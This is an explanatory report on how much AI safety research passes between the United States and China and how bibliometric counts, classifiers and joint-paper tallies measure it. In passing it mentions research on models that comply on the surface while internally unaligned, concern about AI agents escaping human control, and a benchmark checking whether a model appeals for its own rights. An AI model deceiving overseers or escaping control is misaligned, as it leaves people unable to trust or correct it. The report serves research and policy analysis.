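# How much AI safety research passes between the United States and China, and how it is measured

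## The two research communities and the ways research passes between them

AI safety research is meant to stop AI systems from causing serious harm. Researchers in the United States and China both do it, and their work passes between the two countries through joint papers, citations, borrowed methods and data, conferences, translations and people who change jobs. Measuring this exchange requires counting the records it leaves. Most published counts cover all AI research, of which safety is a small part, so their figures can differ widely from those for safety alone.

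Governments and researchers want to measure how much safety research passes between the two countries because it bears on decisions about openness, such as what a laboratory publishes or which foreign partners a university may take on. Officials will judge those decisions differently depending on whether they believe safety knowledge still circulates. Rivals have shared safety technology before. Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, writes that the United States gave the Soviet Union technology for preventing accidental nuclear detonations, but that AI safety has no equivalent yet. The China AI Bulletin, a newsletter that monitors Chinese sources, says that people often discuss coordination with an outdated picture of what Chinese researchers do.

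### What the research consists of

Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making a system pursue what its developers or users intend. Other parts cover misuse and ways to limit the damage if alignment fails. Frontier AI safety is safety research on the most capable general-purpose models.

The best-known training method in alignment is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers a model has given to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score *r*. In the usual version, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)). This depends only on the gap between the two scores. It is one half when the scores are equal and close to one or zero when the gap is wide. The developers then train the first model to give higher-scoring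 answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

An evaluation measures what a finished model does. One example is SALAD-Bench, a set of test questions from the government-backed Shanghai AI Lab. Its subjects include toxic content, manipulation, and help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons, according to *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, from the think tank IAPS. A tester puts the questions to a model and records how often the answers are unsafe.

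Interpretability research studies the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer. *Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models*, a Chinese interpretability paper from March 2026, is motivated by the possibility that a model complies on the surface while its internal representations remain unaligned. Evaluations of answers alone can easily miss this problem.

### Who does it in each country

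In the United States, AI companies do much of the safety research, especially OpenAI and Anthropic. Universities such as Berkeley also contribute, as do independent nonprofits, including METR, Redwood Research, Palisade Research and the Center for AI Safety. In Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, an account of a two-week trip in July 2026, podcast host Nathan Labenz credits the nonprofits with starting nearly all of the Western field. That gives the universities too little credit, but a few private donors did pay for work on catastrophic risks when most academics thought the subject eccentric. The federal government also has a testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute.

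Chinese safety research comes mostly from universities and state-backed laboratories. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that tracks the field, identified 28 key research groups in its July 2026 report, 20 of them at universities, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Shanghai AI Lab contributed to about one paper in ten. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) had named 11 key groups.

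Chinese companies have published less safety research. In 2024 Sheehan found relatively little from the leading ones and called this a notable contrast with their American counterparts. Chinese companies do sometimes work with universities. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* describes a security framework for AI agents that Tsinghua University wrote with the financial technology company Ant Group. AI research as a whole shows a similar difference between the two countries. *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Caixin about an index of AI papers, describes universities and public institutes as the skeleton of research in mainland China. Influence among companies and new laboratories there is concentrated in a few leading ones, while in the United States company research reaches more of the field.

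Several Chinese bodies do work like that of the American and British government institutes, and in February 2025 eight institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) as China's counterpart to them. Its members, listed in DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025), include Tsinghua and Peking universities, Shanghai AI Lab, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), and two research bodies under the industry ministry, one of which is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). The association is a network, with Tsinghua at its centre. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that it mainly represents China abroad and does not test models, though some members do. An American agency looking for a technical partner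 would therefore have to deal with a member institution. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, the Shanghai and Beijing local governments also set up safety laboratories in 2024, which are outside the network.

China has few independent nonprofits working on AI safety. The closest example an American reader is likely to encounter is Concordia AI, which *AI Policy in China* (Ng, 2024) describes as a social enterprise. According to EconoTimes, Chinese law requires a foreign nonprofit either to register an office or to work through a Chinese partner, and money for any temporary project must go into the partner's bank account. An American foundation therefore cannot send a grant directly to unaffiliated researchers in Beijing. The same article cites Nick Corvino's argument in the newsletter ChinaTalk that these rules and the shortage of philanthropy push people towards established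 institutions.

University researchers need papers for their careers, so Chinese safety work tends to appear in bibliographic databases. American companies and nonprofits publish much of theirs on their own websites, as technical posts or reports that accompany a new model. A count of journal and conference papers will therefore include a larger share of the Chinese work than of the American, and a citation database may miss the connection when a Chinese paper builds on an Anthropic web post.

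### What *anquan* means

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean "safety" or "security", and readers must tell from context which is meant. It occurs twice in the title of a draft national standard for generative AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translates the first as part of "cybersecurity" and the second as "safety" in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Both translations are reasonable, but few English readers would guess from the words "basic safety requirements" that the standard, according to the translators' summary, is mainly about content that the Communist Party objects to, from pornography and defamation to criticism of its monopoly on power.

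Some translators, including Sheehan and Ding, write "safety/security" when the meaning of *anquan* is unclear. Ding does so in *ChinAI #343*, an issue of a newsletter of translations from Chinese. Sometimes the context makes the meaning clear. In July 2024 the Party leadership called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*. The phrase came after food and drug safety and biosafety in a passage on threats to the public, while a separate section dealt with AI-generated content. Sheehan concluded from this placement that the leadership had large-scale dangers in mind, though which ones remained unclear.

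The word also has political weight. Xi Jinping often discusses the balance between security and development in his speeches, and DigiChina finds it unsurprising that a Chinese safety institute has both in its name. CnAISDA's Chinese name puts development before safety, while its English name reverses the order.

Sources disagree about how far the official Chinese meaning of AI safety departs from the Western one. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Party's political goals remain central to it and constrain what companies and scientists can do. Labenz came away with a different impression. According to Cognitive Revolution, the company staff he spoke to treated political content as a problem they had largely dealt with, and talked constantly about AI agents that might escape human control. Labenz could not name these people, and those who agree to meet a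 visiting American podcaster are not a random sample. Both descriptions can be true of a single institution. CAICT's test platform scores models for gender bias, violent content and "public order and morality", and according to IAPS one of its benchmarks also appears to check whether a model appeals for rights of its own.

A Chinese keyword search for AI *anquan* returns papers on network security and content filtering as well as alignment, while an English search for "AI safety" returns a different mixture. Because the two totals count different things, a ratio between them means very little.

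### Six routes and their traces

Bibliometrics is the statistical study of publications, authors and citations. Most studies of the exchange assign papers to countries by affiliation, the institution an author gives on the paper, whatever the author's nationality. A joint paper has at least one author at an American institution and one at a Chinese institution.

| Route | Trace it leaves | What can pass without that trace |
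|---|---|---|
| Joint papers | Authors' names and affiliations | Advice and drafts from people who do not become co-authors |
| Citations | Reference lists | Work that researchers read but do not cite |
| Borrowed methods and data | Descriptions of methods, code, names of datasets and models | Methods that a company uses and never publishes |
| Conferences and dialogues | Programmes, speaker lists, joint statements | Closed sessions and private conversation |
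| Translation | The translated text, with its date and publisher | Internal summaries and machine translation |
| Movement of people | Career records, changes of affiliation | Short visits, and whatever a person knows but has not written down |

Joint papers are the easiest to count, but their content varies. In October 2023 Andrew Yao and Xue Lan of Tsinghua co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and others. It is a joint paper by the usual definition, but it is mostly an argument about policy and research priorities, so it is little evidence of whether the two sides do experiments together. A dataset restricted to journals and conference proceedings would leave out other shared writing, such as the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which lists a contributor from Concordia AI and one from Berkeley.

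**Citations** can show where an idea came from. *R²AI*, a 2025 paper whose last author is Shanghai AI Lab's director, Zhou Bowen, cites a Western research agenda called Guaranteed Safe AI in its opening paragraph. A citation in that position probably signals influence, but a database normally counts it the same as one in a long string of references, which may be a courtesy.

Borrowed methods and data often appear in software before they appear in a reference list. Shanghai AI Lab's evaluation platform OpenCompass includes TruthfulQA, a truthfulness test written by researchers at Oxford and OpenAI. Anyone who runs the platform can use its questions without citing the test. Policies spread in much the same way. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes risk evaluations from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI that build on "global best practices".

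**Conferences** produce programmes and, occasionally, a signed statement. BAAI has included an AI safety forum in its annual conference, with talks by Chinese scientists and by foreigners such as Russell. The programme shows who spoke but not what attendees learned. Smaller meetings may produce only a news story. For example, Maxwell (2026) reported in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI*, written for a local San Francisco site, that in October 2026 a Concordia AI delegation briefed technical staff at OpenAI's headquarters.

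**Translation** leaves a text that researchers can compare with the original to see what the translator changed. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* describes Chinese versions of well-known Western essays that drop or soften the passages about US–China rivalry. The readers of these versions include journalists and company researchers, who seldom write papers with reference lists but who, AI Frontiers suggests, pass the ideas on to regulators.

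**Movement of people** appears in the data as a change of affiliation. Yao was born in China, spent thirty years at American universities and moved to Tsinghua in 2004. Yao's papers count as American before the move and Chinese after it. The skills and friendships Yao brought along appear in the data only where they later produce a joint paper.

### Exchange that leaves no trace

During Labenz's trip, a large Chinese technology company told the visitors that it runs an AI agent that reads the American safety debate and files a daily report, which nobody outside the company would otherwise know. At the opening of a safety hub at Tsinghua, researchers showed slides with the logos of METR, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute as prior work and inspiration. Cognitive Revolution could find no English coverage of the event, only Tsinghua's own announcement in Chinese, so a search limited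 to English sources would have missed the American influence on the hub.

A third case is harder to interpret. At an event around Shanghai's World AI Conference, Labenz saw a talk on confining a model's dangerous abilities to certain components so that an operator could switch them off. No paper or preprint turned up afterwards. The idea closely resembles work by the American company AE Studio with Anthropic, and Labenz thought the speakers had discovered it independently. They may have, since people who build the same technology run into the same problems. But the American work grew out of a paper on "gradient routing" that had been public since October 2024, and the speakers could have read it. We can't tell which explanation is right from the resemblance or the lack of a citation.

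The same doubt applies to trends. The number of traces in a year is the number of exchanges multiplied by the share that leave a trace. Suppose there are 100 exchanges in a year and half lead to a joint paper, so the count is 50. If there are 100 exchanges again the next year, but researchers have become wary of putting their names together and only a quarter lead to a joint paper, the count falls to 25. Co-authorship has indeed fallen, but concluding that exchange has fallen too means assuming that the share stayed the same, and publication data alone cannot show whether it did.

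## Deciding which papers count as AI safety research

The number of papers counted as AI safety research can change more than tenfold depending on the definition used. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at CSET, uses a very broad one. Its *Still a drop in the bucket*, published in 2025, reports about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023, 12% of them with authors at Chinese institutions. That is about 5,400 articles, or 75 a month. Concordia AI, which counts only work on frontier models, found an average of six Chinese papers a month from about April to October 2023. Output was growing quickly, so ETO's monthly figure for 2023 alone would be higher than 75, and the gap would be wider.

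ETO is right to count a study of bias in a small credit-scoring model, and Concordia AI is right to leave it out, because they define safety research differently. Anyone who hears that China publishes "a lot of" or "hardly any" safety research therefore needs to know which kind of count the claim uses.

### A trained classifier

ETO's database, the Merged Academic Corpus, holds more than 280 million scholarly articles. That is too many for people to sort by hand, so ETO trained a classifier, a program that predicts whether a human reader would call an article safety research.

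The human readers used a written definition. ETO counts a paper as safety research if its main subject is how to make AI systems do what they are meant to do in real-world use, with "minimal adverse side effects". This includes explainability, unwanted bias and robustness (how well a system handles noisy or hostile inputs), as well as alignment and monitoring. Much of this work has little to do with the most capable models. ETO's 2024 *The state of global AI safety research* lists algorithmic fairness, gender bias and data poisoning among the notable clusters of papers.

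The definition is broad, but it omits some writing that matters for exchange between the two countries. ETO ordinarily excludes research agendas and is less likely to include papers on public policy. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* is a joint paper, but it would probably fail on both grounds. Bengio, Hinton, Yao and others first posted it in 2023 under a different title and published it in *Science* in May 2024.

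ETO's *Documentation* for the corpus describes how the classifier came about:

1. A separate model picked out the AI articles, looking only at those from 2010 or later with an English title or abstract.
2. ETO staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as safety research or not.
3. The team assembled 83 rules that guess the answer automatically. Of these, 69 look for words, patterns or dates, and 14 use groups of similar articles.
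4. Software combined the rules' guesses into provisional labels for a larger set, which included 15,000 articles that nobody had marked.
5. ETO trained a statistical model on the provisional labels and ran it over the English-language AI articles in the corpus.

No classifier trained on these labels can draw a sharp boundary, because the readers often disagreed. Other CSET researchers marked 256 of the articles independently, and their answers matched in 75% of cases. For comparison, two people who each said yes to 30% of papers at random would agree 58% of the time.

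ETO tested the classifier on articles that people had marked. Its precision was 73.1%, meaning that about 73 of every 100 articles it labelled as safety research really were. Its recall was 79.8%, meaning that it found about 80 of every 100 real safety articles. If both rates held across the corpus, the wrongly included articles and the missed ones would nearly cancel out in the total. About 32,900 of the 45,000 articles would be genuine, and the true total, including those the classifier missed, would be about 41,000.

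However, precision is probably worse in the corpus than in the test. ETO also reports F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for safety articles alone and averaged over safety and other articles. These scores imply that about three in ten of the test articles were on safety. In AI research as a whole the proportion is nearer one in fifty, so for each safety article there are far more other articles that the classifier could mislabel as safety work. ETO also gives one precision figure for all articles, not one for each country. If the classifier wrongly accepts more engineering papers from China than from the United States, for example, it will exaggerate the Chinese share, and readers could not tell from the published scores.

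### Why the American share fell

ETO has published results from the classifier twice, and the American figures differ considerably between the two. All the figures below cover safety research in ETO's broad sense. "Top-cited" means the most-cited 10% of each year's articles. An article with authors in two countries counts once for each country.

| | 2024 post | 2025 post |
|---|---|---|
| Years covered | 2017–2022 | 2018–2023 |
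| Safety articles | about 30,000 | about 45,000 |
| Share of all AI research | 2% | about 2% |
| Articles with American authors | 40% | 30% |
| Articles with Chinese authors | 12% | 12% |
| Articles with European authors | 19% | 18% |
| Top-cited articles with American authors | 58% | 44% |
| Top-cited articles with Chinese authors | 20% | 18% |
| Top-cited articles with European authors | 15% | 17% |

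The 14-percentage-point fall in the United States' share of the best-cited safety research is very unlikely to reflect a real loss in a single year. The two periods share five of their six years, so if the records for those years had stayed the same, the whole fall would have to come from removing 2017 and adding 2023.

ETO's records for the earlier years almost certainly changed between its 2024 and 2025 posts. The 2024 figures imply about 1,740 American top-cited articles (58% of 3,000), and the 2025 figures imply about 1,980 (44% of 4,500). The 2025 figures drop 2017, which had perhaps 2,000 safety articles and so 200 top-cited ones, and add 2023. If the records for the other years had stayed the same, 2023 would have contributed about 1,700 top-cited articles. At most 440 of those could be American, even if every top-cited article from 2017 was American. The American share would have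 had to drop from 58% to about a quarter in one year, yet nine of the ten institutions with the most safety articles in the 2025 post were American, with Tsinghua the exception.

ETO does not explain the change, but one possible cause is incomplete data. The corpus documentation warns that the latest two years may be materially incomplete, so articles from 2021 and 2022 were probably added after the first post. If a smaller share of the added articles than of the earlier ones came from American institutions, the American share would fall without any change in who was doing the research.

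Missing affiliations are another possible explanation for the fall in the American share, but only if they were concentrated among American articles or hid a real Chinese gain. ETO's *Documentation* for the Research Almanac, the public dashboard behind both posts, explains that an article with no recorded affiliation stays in the total but may drop out of the country figures. More missing affiliations would therefore lower the American share, but if they were spread evenly, they would lower every country's share in proportion. A fall from 40% to 30% in the American share of all safety articles would then come with a fall from 12% to 9% in the Chinese share, but the Chinese share did not change.

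A later overhaul of the corpus can't explain the difference between the two posts, because the change log dates it to October 2025, after the second post. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* describes the overhaul, which added more than 3.5 million country affiliations. It also removed Web of Science, a commercial source, which reduced the number of publications by roughly 7%. The dashboard's current figures may therefore match neither post.

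In its 2025 post, ETO says American authors dropped only "a couple percentage points" relative to European ones, and cautions that the difference may mean nothing. But in the published figures, the American lead over Europe among top-cited articles shrank from 43 points to 27. ETO's comment would make sense if it had recalculated the older figures with newer data before comparing them, though it doesn't mention this in the post.

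The 58% and 44% figures should not be read as a trend, because a fair comparison would apply one version of the data to both periods. Researchers could make that comparison without access to ETO's corpus. CSET publishes a file of the classifier's predictions for English-language works in OpenAlex, an open database of publications. According to ETO's *Documentation* for the file, these predictions come from the same classifiers that ETO uses for its corpus. A researcher could download the file once, attach countries from OpenAlex and recount both periods.

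### Selection by hand

People choose the papers in Concordia AI's database. For its spring 2024 report, Concordia AI collected papers and preprints (papers posted online before peer review) with a "substantial contribution from Chinese authors", and kept only those about frontier models, meaning large models and AI models for scientific research, such as those that biologists use to design organisms. The report excludes research on military weapons and most of what English speakers call AI security, including the protection of a model's weights from theft. It includes research on the misuse of models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and on attacks that trick a frontier model into misbehaving.

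A human reader can tell when "alignment" in a paper's title refers to matching images with captions, which a program may miss. But Concordia AI reports no error rate for its selection, and ETO's experience suggests that a second group of readers would have disagreed with the first about many borderline papers.

The rule also affects which subjects appear strong or weak. Concordia AI found little Chinese interpretability research, which it attributes partly to much of that work using models too small to qualify. The finding may therefore understate how much Chinese researchers study interpretability.

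The monthly count of papers has risen steeply. It averaged six in mid-2023 and nearly 15 over the next six months. Concordia AI's July 2026 report put it at about 36 for June 2025 and 57 for April 2026, according to EconoTimes. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first two are averages over several months and the last two are for single months. A single month can be unusually high or low because researchers tend to post papers around conference deadlines. Shanghai AI Lab contributes to about one paper in ten, so a busy month there could also add several.

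The increase is too large for such effects to explain away, but its meaning is less certain. A researcher who tested the robustness of a small image classifier in 2021 may run much the same experiment on a large language model today. Only the newer paper would satisfy the frontier rule, so the count rises even though the researcher has not taken up a new problem. Comparing 2024 with 2026 also assumes that Concordia AI applied the same rule throughout.

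The number of key research groups depends even more on the method. Concordia AI called a group "key" if at least one of its researchers had been among the last two or three authors, who usually direct the work, on three or more papers. This stricter test cut the list from 13 groups in October 2023 to 11 the following spring, even though the number of papers was rising. Concordia AI removed five groups, merged two and added four. By July 2026 the list had grown to 28. If the threshold is still three papers, some of this growth comes from the overall rise in publishing, which brings more researchers to the threshold.

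Deciding which groups count as Chinese also takes judgment. Concordia AI included Microsoft Research Asia, which belongs to an American company, among its 11 groups. It left ByteDance's research arm off its map of groups in China because researchers based in the United States had done the relevant work. ETO assigns each organisation to a country automatically, so it could well have counted the ByteDance papers as Chinese if they gave only the company's name.

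Concordia AI's database covers only Chinese papers. It can show growth in China but not China's share of frontier safety research, because nobody has applied the same inclusion rule to American papers.

### Keyword filters

The easiest method is a keyword search. A researcher downloads titles and abstracts, for example those of every paper at a conference, and counts the papers that contain any term on a list, such as "jailbreak" or "AI safety". Other people can repeat the search exactly and see how the count changes when they add or remove a term.

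Researchers may combine keywords with another method. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, searched OpenAlex for titles and abstracts containing terms such as "language model", "GPT" and "transformer". They limited the search to five American AI companies and six American universities, then used OpenAI's o3-mini to help decide which papers were about safety and reliability. Including research from OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites, they counted 1,178 safety papers out of 9,439 on generative AI, or about one in eight.

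That is six times ETO's proportion of one in fifty. Most of the difference probably comes from the papers each project started with. ETO started with all kinds of AI research from around the world, while Strauss and colleagues looked only at generative AI research from leading American institutions. Percentages for "safety's share of AI research" are therefore not comparable unless their denominators match. The two projects also defined safety differently. Strauss and colleagues included no Chinese institutions, so their study can't show safety's share of Chinese AI research.

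Keyword searches include some irrelevant papers and miss some relevant ones. "Alignment" also describes matching sentences between two languages, and a paper on stopping a chatbot from giving bomb-making instructions may never use the word "safety". A search based on terms from American papers could miss more of the Chinese ones, because *anquan* means both safety and security, and some Chinese authors may write "security" in an English abstract where an American would write "safety". Researchers can check for these errors by reading a random sample of the papers the search rejected and another of those it accepted.

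### One set of papers, three Chinese shares

The choice of method can matter a lot. Suppose there are 1,000 papers, each written in a single country, on the following topics.

| Topic | Papers | Chinese papers | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness of small models | 400 | 100 | 25% |
| Fairness and explainability | 400 | 20 | 5% |
| Safety of frontier models | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| All topics | 1,000 | 180 | 18% |

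In an invented set of 1,000 papers, all of them count as safety research under a broad definition like ETO's, and 18% are Chinese. Under a narrow definition like Concordia AI's, only the 200 papers on frontier models count, and 30% of those are Chinese. If the phrase "AI safety" occurs in 100 of the abstracts and ten of those papers are Chinese, a search for the phrase puts China's share at 10%. Using the same papers and making no errors, one analyst could report that China does nearly a third of safety research and another that it does a tenth. With different invented numbers, the narrow definition could just as easily give China a smaller share than the broad one.

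Trends can mislead in the same way. A few years later there might again be 1,000 papers, but with 600 about frontier models and 200 on each of the other topics. Even if China's share within each topic has not changed, its overall share under the broad definition will have risen from 18% to 24%, because the field has moved towards the topic where China was already strongest. Readers can detect this only if the analyst publishes the shares by topic as well as the total.

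### Papers missing from the counts

Papers published only in Chinese are the best-known gap. ETO requires an English title or abstract, but removing that requirement would not solve the problem, because many Chinese journals are missing from the corpus altogether. Even an article with an English abstract can be absent if it appeared in one of them. ETO used to cover these journals better but lost coverage because, according to the Almanac's documentation, Chinese policies have made publication data hard to obtain from abroad. A comparison between old and new versions of the corpus could therefore show a fall in Chinese research that actually reflects reduced access to the data.

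Leaving out Chinese-language papers makes any ETO figure for Chinese safety output too low, by an unknown amount. It probably affects counts of joint papers less, since teams with American members usually write in English. The omission may be serious for studies of borrowed methods, because Chinese-language articles that adapt American techniques are the evidence those studies need.

Unpublished company research is missing from every list, and there is no way to estimate how much exists. Some published company work is missing too. Strauss and colleagues found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex and had to collect them separately. An analyst who relies on OpenAlex alone will omit one of the most important American safety laboratories.

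The database also lacks the authors' institutions for some papers. In ETO's full corpus, which covers every academic field, 21% of articles have no author data and 28% of the distinct organisations have no country. The rates for AI safety could be quite different. If one safety article in five had no country, the 30% American share in the 2025 post would become 37.5% of the articles whose country is known, and the 12% Chinese share would become 15%.

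The ratio between the two countries would stay at 2.5 to 1 if the gaps affected both equally, which makes it a little safer to quote than either country's share. It can still change when the underlying records change. In ETO's 2024 post, it was 3.3 to 1.

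## Counting papers written jointly by American and Chinese institutions

Several organisations have counted joint papers in AI research as a whole, with widely different totals. The National Science Board's *Artificial Intelligence Publication Output and International Collaboration* (2023) gives 13,631 for the twenty years to 2022. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023*, from Stanford's AI institute (HAI), gives 10,470 for 2021 alone.

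Most of the gap probably comes from the choice of papers. The National Science Board drew on journals and conference proceedings that the Scopus database classifies as AI. Stanford HAI used CSET's corpus, which also included preprints and theses and relied on a classifier to judge each English-language paper individually. A paper in a medical journal that uses machine learning would usually appear only in Stanford HAI's count.

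Once the papers are chosen, the count takes four steps:

1. Collect the institutions that each author gives on the paper.
2. Assign each institution to a country. ETO does this with software that matches the names and addresses in its sources to known organisations.
3. Decide how to credit a paper that involves more than one country.
4. Choose a denominator, if the result is to be a rate.

Missing data hide joint papers more often than other papers, because an analyst has to identify the countries of both institutions. Suppose a database has the right country for 80% of institutions and the gaps are random. An analyst can then place 80% of the papers from a single institution, but can recognise only 64% (0.8 × 0.8) of those by one American and one Chinese institution. Errors can also make a paper look joint when it isn't, for example when software links a hospital in Boston to a city in China.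 ETO leaves out any year in which two countries have fewer than 25 joint papers, because it considers such small numbers unreliable.

Full counting credits each country on a paper with one whole paper, while fractional counting divides the credit among them. If a paper has three authors at Tsinghua and one at Berkeley, full counting gives China and the United States one paper each. Fractional counting gives them half a paper each if the analyst divides by country, or three quarters to China and one quarter to the United States if the analyst divides by author.

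Studies of joint papers mostly use full counting. In ETO's data, a paper by New York University, Oxford and Peking University counts once for each of the three pairs of countries, so adding up the pairs gives more collaborations than papers. Fractional counting suits comparisons of national output because the shares add up to 100%, but it sharply lowers the joint rate. If American institutions appear on 1,200 papers, of which 180 are joint with China and the rest purely American, the joint rate is 15% under full counting. Under fractional counting, each joint paper counts as half an American paper, so the joint rate is 90 out of 1,110, or 8%.

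### Authors and laboratories that are hard to place

A paper by a single author can count as joint if the author has affiliations in both countries. ETO counts every pair of countries among the institutions on a paper, so a professor who lists both Tsinghua and a Californian university appears to satisfy the rule without a co-author. In *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, AlShebli, Memon and colleagues (2024) counted such people in both countries when they measured each country's workforce, but excluded them when they studied moves between countries. For studies of contact between people, it would help to report the joint total both with and without the papers that depend on a dual affiliation.

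Some datasets count Hong Kong as part of China, and others count it separately. Stanford HAI and ETO both list certain territories separately, so their figures for China probably leave out Hong Kong's universities. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (Zhou, Pan and Ke, 2026) lists two addresses, Nanjing University and City University of Hong Kong, the latter in "Hong Kong, China". The paper is an international collaboration if Hong Kong is counted separately, and purely Chinese if it is not. A paper by Stanford and City University of Hong Kong alone would be a US–China joint paper only if Hong Kong counted as China.

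Microsoft Research Asia poses a similar problem because it is in Beijing but belongs to an American company. Under a rule based on location, a paper its staff write with Microsoft colleagues in the United States is joint, even though everyone on it has the same employer. Counting by ownership excludes that paper but includes one written with Tsinghua. Location is the better rule for asking whether researchers in the two countries work together, and AlShebli and colleagues use it, noting that institutions in China may not be Chinese. The choice matters especially for older data, since Microsoft's arrival was one of the first big interactions between the two countries in AI, according to an account published by ChinaTalk.

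Chinese students at American universities, of whom there are many, count as American under all of these rules. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, write that researchers from China have long been among the largest contributors to leading AI research at American companies and universities. According to a Paulson Institute study cited by KrASIA, 38% of the top AI researchers at American organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities. A paper by a Chinese doctoral student and an adviser at Berkeley counts as an American paper, even if the student discusses the work every week with friends in Beijing.

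Authors' names are not a reliable guide to their nationality. AlShebli and colleagues used software that estimates ancestry from names and found that at least 96% of the AI scientists who moved in either direction between the two countries had Asian ancestry. The software can't distinguish a Chinese citizen from an American whose grandparents came from China.

An existing collaboration can start to produce joint papers when one of the researchers returns to China. If two colleagues at Stanford write a paper together, it counts as American. If one of them then takes a job at Peking University, their next paper together counts as joint. If the other also moves to an institution in Beijing, their later papers count as Chinese.

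Scientists' moves between the two countries have a large effect on the number of joint papers. AlShebli and colleagues compared AI scientists who had moved with scientists who had not but had similar career lengths, output and citations. Among scientists who had moved from the United States to China, 54% of later papers had a US-based co-author, against 3% for the comparison group. Among those who had moved from China to the United States, 42% of later papers had a China-based co-author, against 1.5%. The rate for scientists who moved to China fell from 57% just after the move to about 36% a decade later, while the rate for those who moved to the United States rose slightly, from 45% to 51%.

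A count of joint papers is therefore partly a record of past migration. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026), by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China, examines where leading researchers work. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* reports that the share working in China rose from 27.1% in 2022 to 40.6% in 2025, with more Chinese researchers choosing to stay at home. If researchers who never leave collaborate as rarely as the comparison group did, joint papers could become a smaller share of Chinese research even if no existing collaboration ends.

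### A fall in 2021 that became a rise

The most quoted figure comes from the 2022 edition of the AI Index, Stanford HAI's annual report. Stanford HAI's *China and the United States* (2022) reports 9,660 joint AI papers in 2021, five times the number in 2010 but slightly below the 2019 peak.

Journalists focused on the decline. Feng's *US-China collaboration in AI papers drops amid ongoing tech war* reported a fall from above 10,000 the year before. Tech Monitor called it the first fall since at least 2010, which is inconsistent with a 2019 peak. It said the cause was probably the China Initiative, a US Justice Department programme against espionage. Raymond Perrault, co-chair of the committee behind the AI Index, said it was unclear whether the dip reflected a lag in the data, a temporary disruption or something more fundamental.

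The fall no longer appeared in the 2023 edition. Stanford HAI now gave 10,470 joint papers for 2021, 8% more than it had reported before and 2.1% above the revised figure for 2020. CSET had spent another year collecting records and had also added Chinese-language papers found with keywords. Late records alone are unlikely to explain the revision. The reported growth since 2010 dropped from fivefold to roughly fourfold, so the 2010 figure must have risen as well, even though records for 2010 should have been nearly complete long before.

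ETO's tracker also showed a small rise of about 3% in 2021. This is weak confirmation because the tracker and the AI Index both use CSET's data.

Later figures from the same group are much lower. The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025) cites ETO for a total of more than 46,000 joint papers in a decade, while the 2023 AI Index gave about 20,700 for 2020 and 2021 alone. CSET most likely began selecting AI papers more narrowly, since the worldwide total fell too. The 2023 edition gave almost 500,000 AI publications for 2021, while Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* gave about 240,000 for 2022, after growth of 1.1% that year. Dividing the 10,470 joint papers by the older world total gives 2.1%, and dividing by the newer one gives about 4.4%, so the joint count and the world total should come from the same edition.

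The best-known figure for recent years comes from a single conference, NeurIPS 2025. WIRED, an American technology magazine, found that 141 of the 5,290 papers there, or about 3%, had authors at both American and Chinese institutions. NeurIPS is one of the most selective AI conferences and, according to KrASIA, received 21,575 submissions that year.

All the counts in this table are for AI research as a whole.

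| Source | Papers covered | Joint papers |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, 2022 edition | CSET's corpus, 2021 | 9,660 |
| Stanford HAI, 2023 edition | CSET's corpus, 2021 | 10,470 |
| ETO, cited by The National | CSET's corpus, about ten years | more than 46,000 |
| National Science Board | Scopus journals and proceedings classed as AI, 2003–2022 | 13,631 |
| WIRED | NeurIPS 2025 | 141 |

### Joint papers as a share of each country's research

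WIRED's 3% is a share of all the papers at the conference, including those with no American or Chinese author, so the rate for either country alone would be higher. In the National Science Board's figures, the percentage varies widely with the total used: the 13,631 joint papers are 10.2% of the 133,601 American papers, 5.0% of the 274,096 Chinese papers, and 3.5% of the papers from either country.

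The rates can also move in opposite directions. Zhou and colleagues studied about 494,000 papers from AI conferences and journals between 1990 and 2021. They found that American papers increasingly had Chinese co-authors, while the share of Chinese papers with American co-authors had declined slightly since 2017. These invented numbers show how both can be true:

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
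| American papers | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Chinese papers | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Joint papers | 100 | 180 |
| Joint papers as a share of American papers | 10% | 15% |
| Joint papers as a share of Chinese papers | 10% | 9% |

Joint papers grew by 80%, faster than American output, which grew by 20%, but slower than Chinese output, which doubled. A writer could therefore use the same 180 papers to report either that collaboration had nearly doubled or that China was turning away from American partners.

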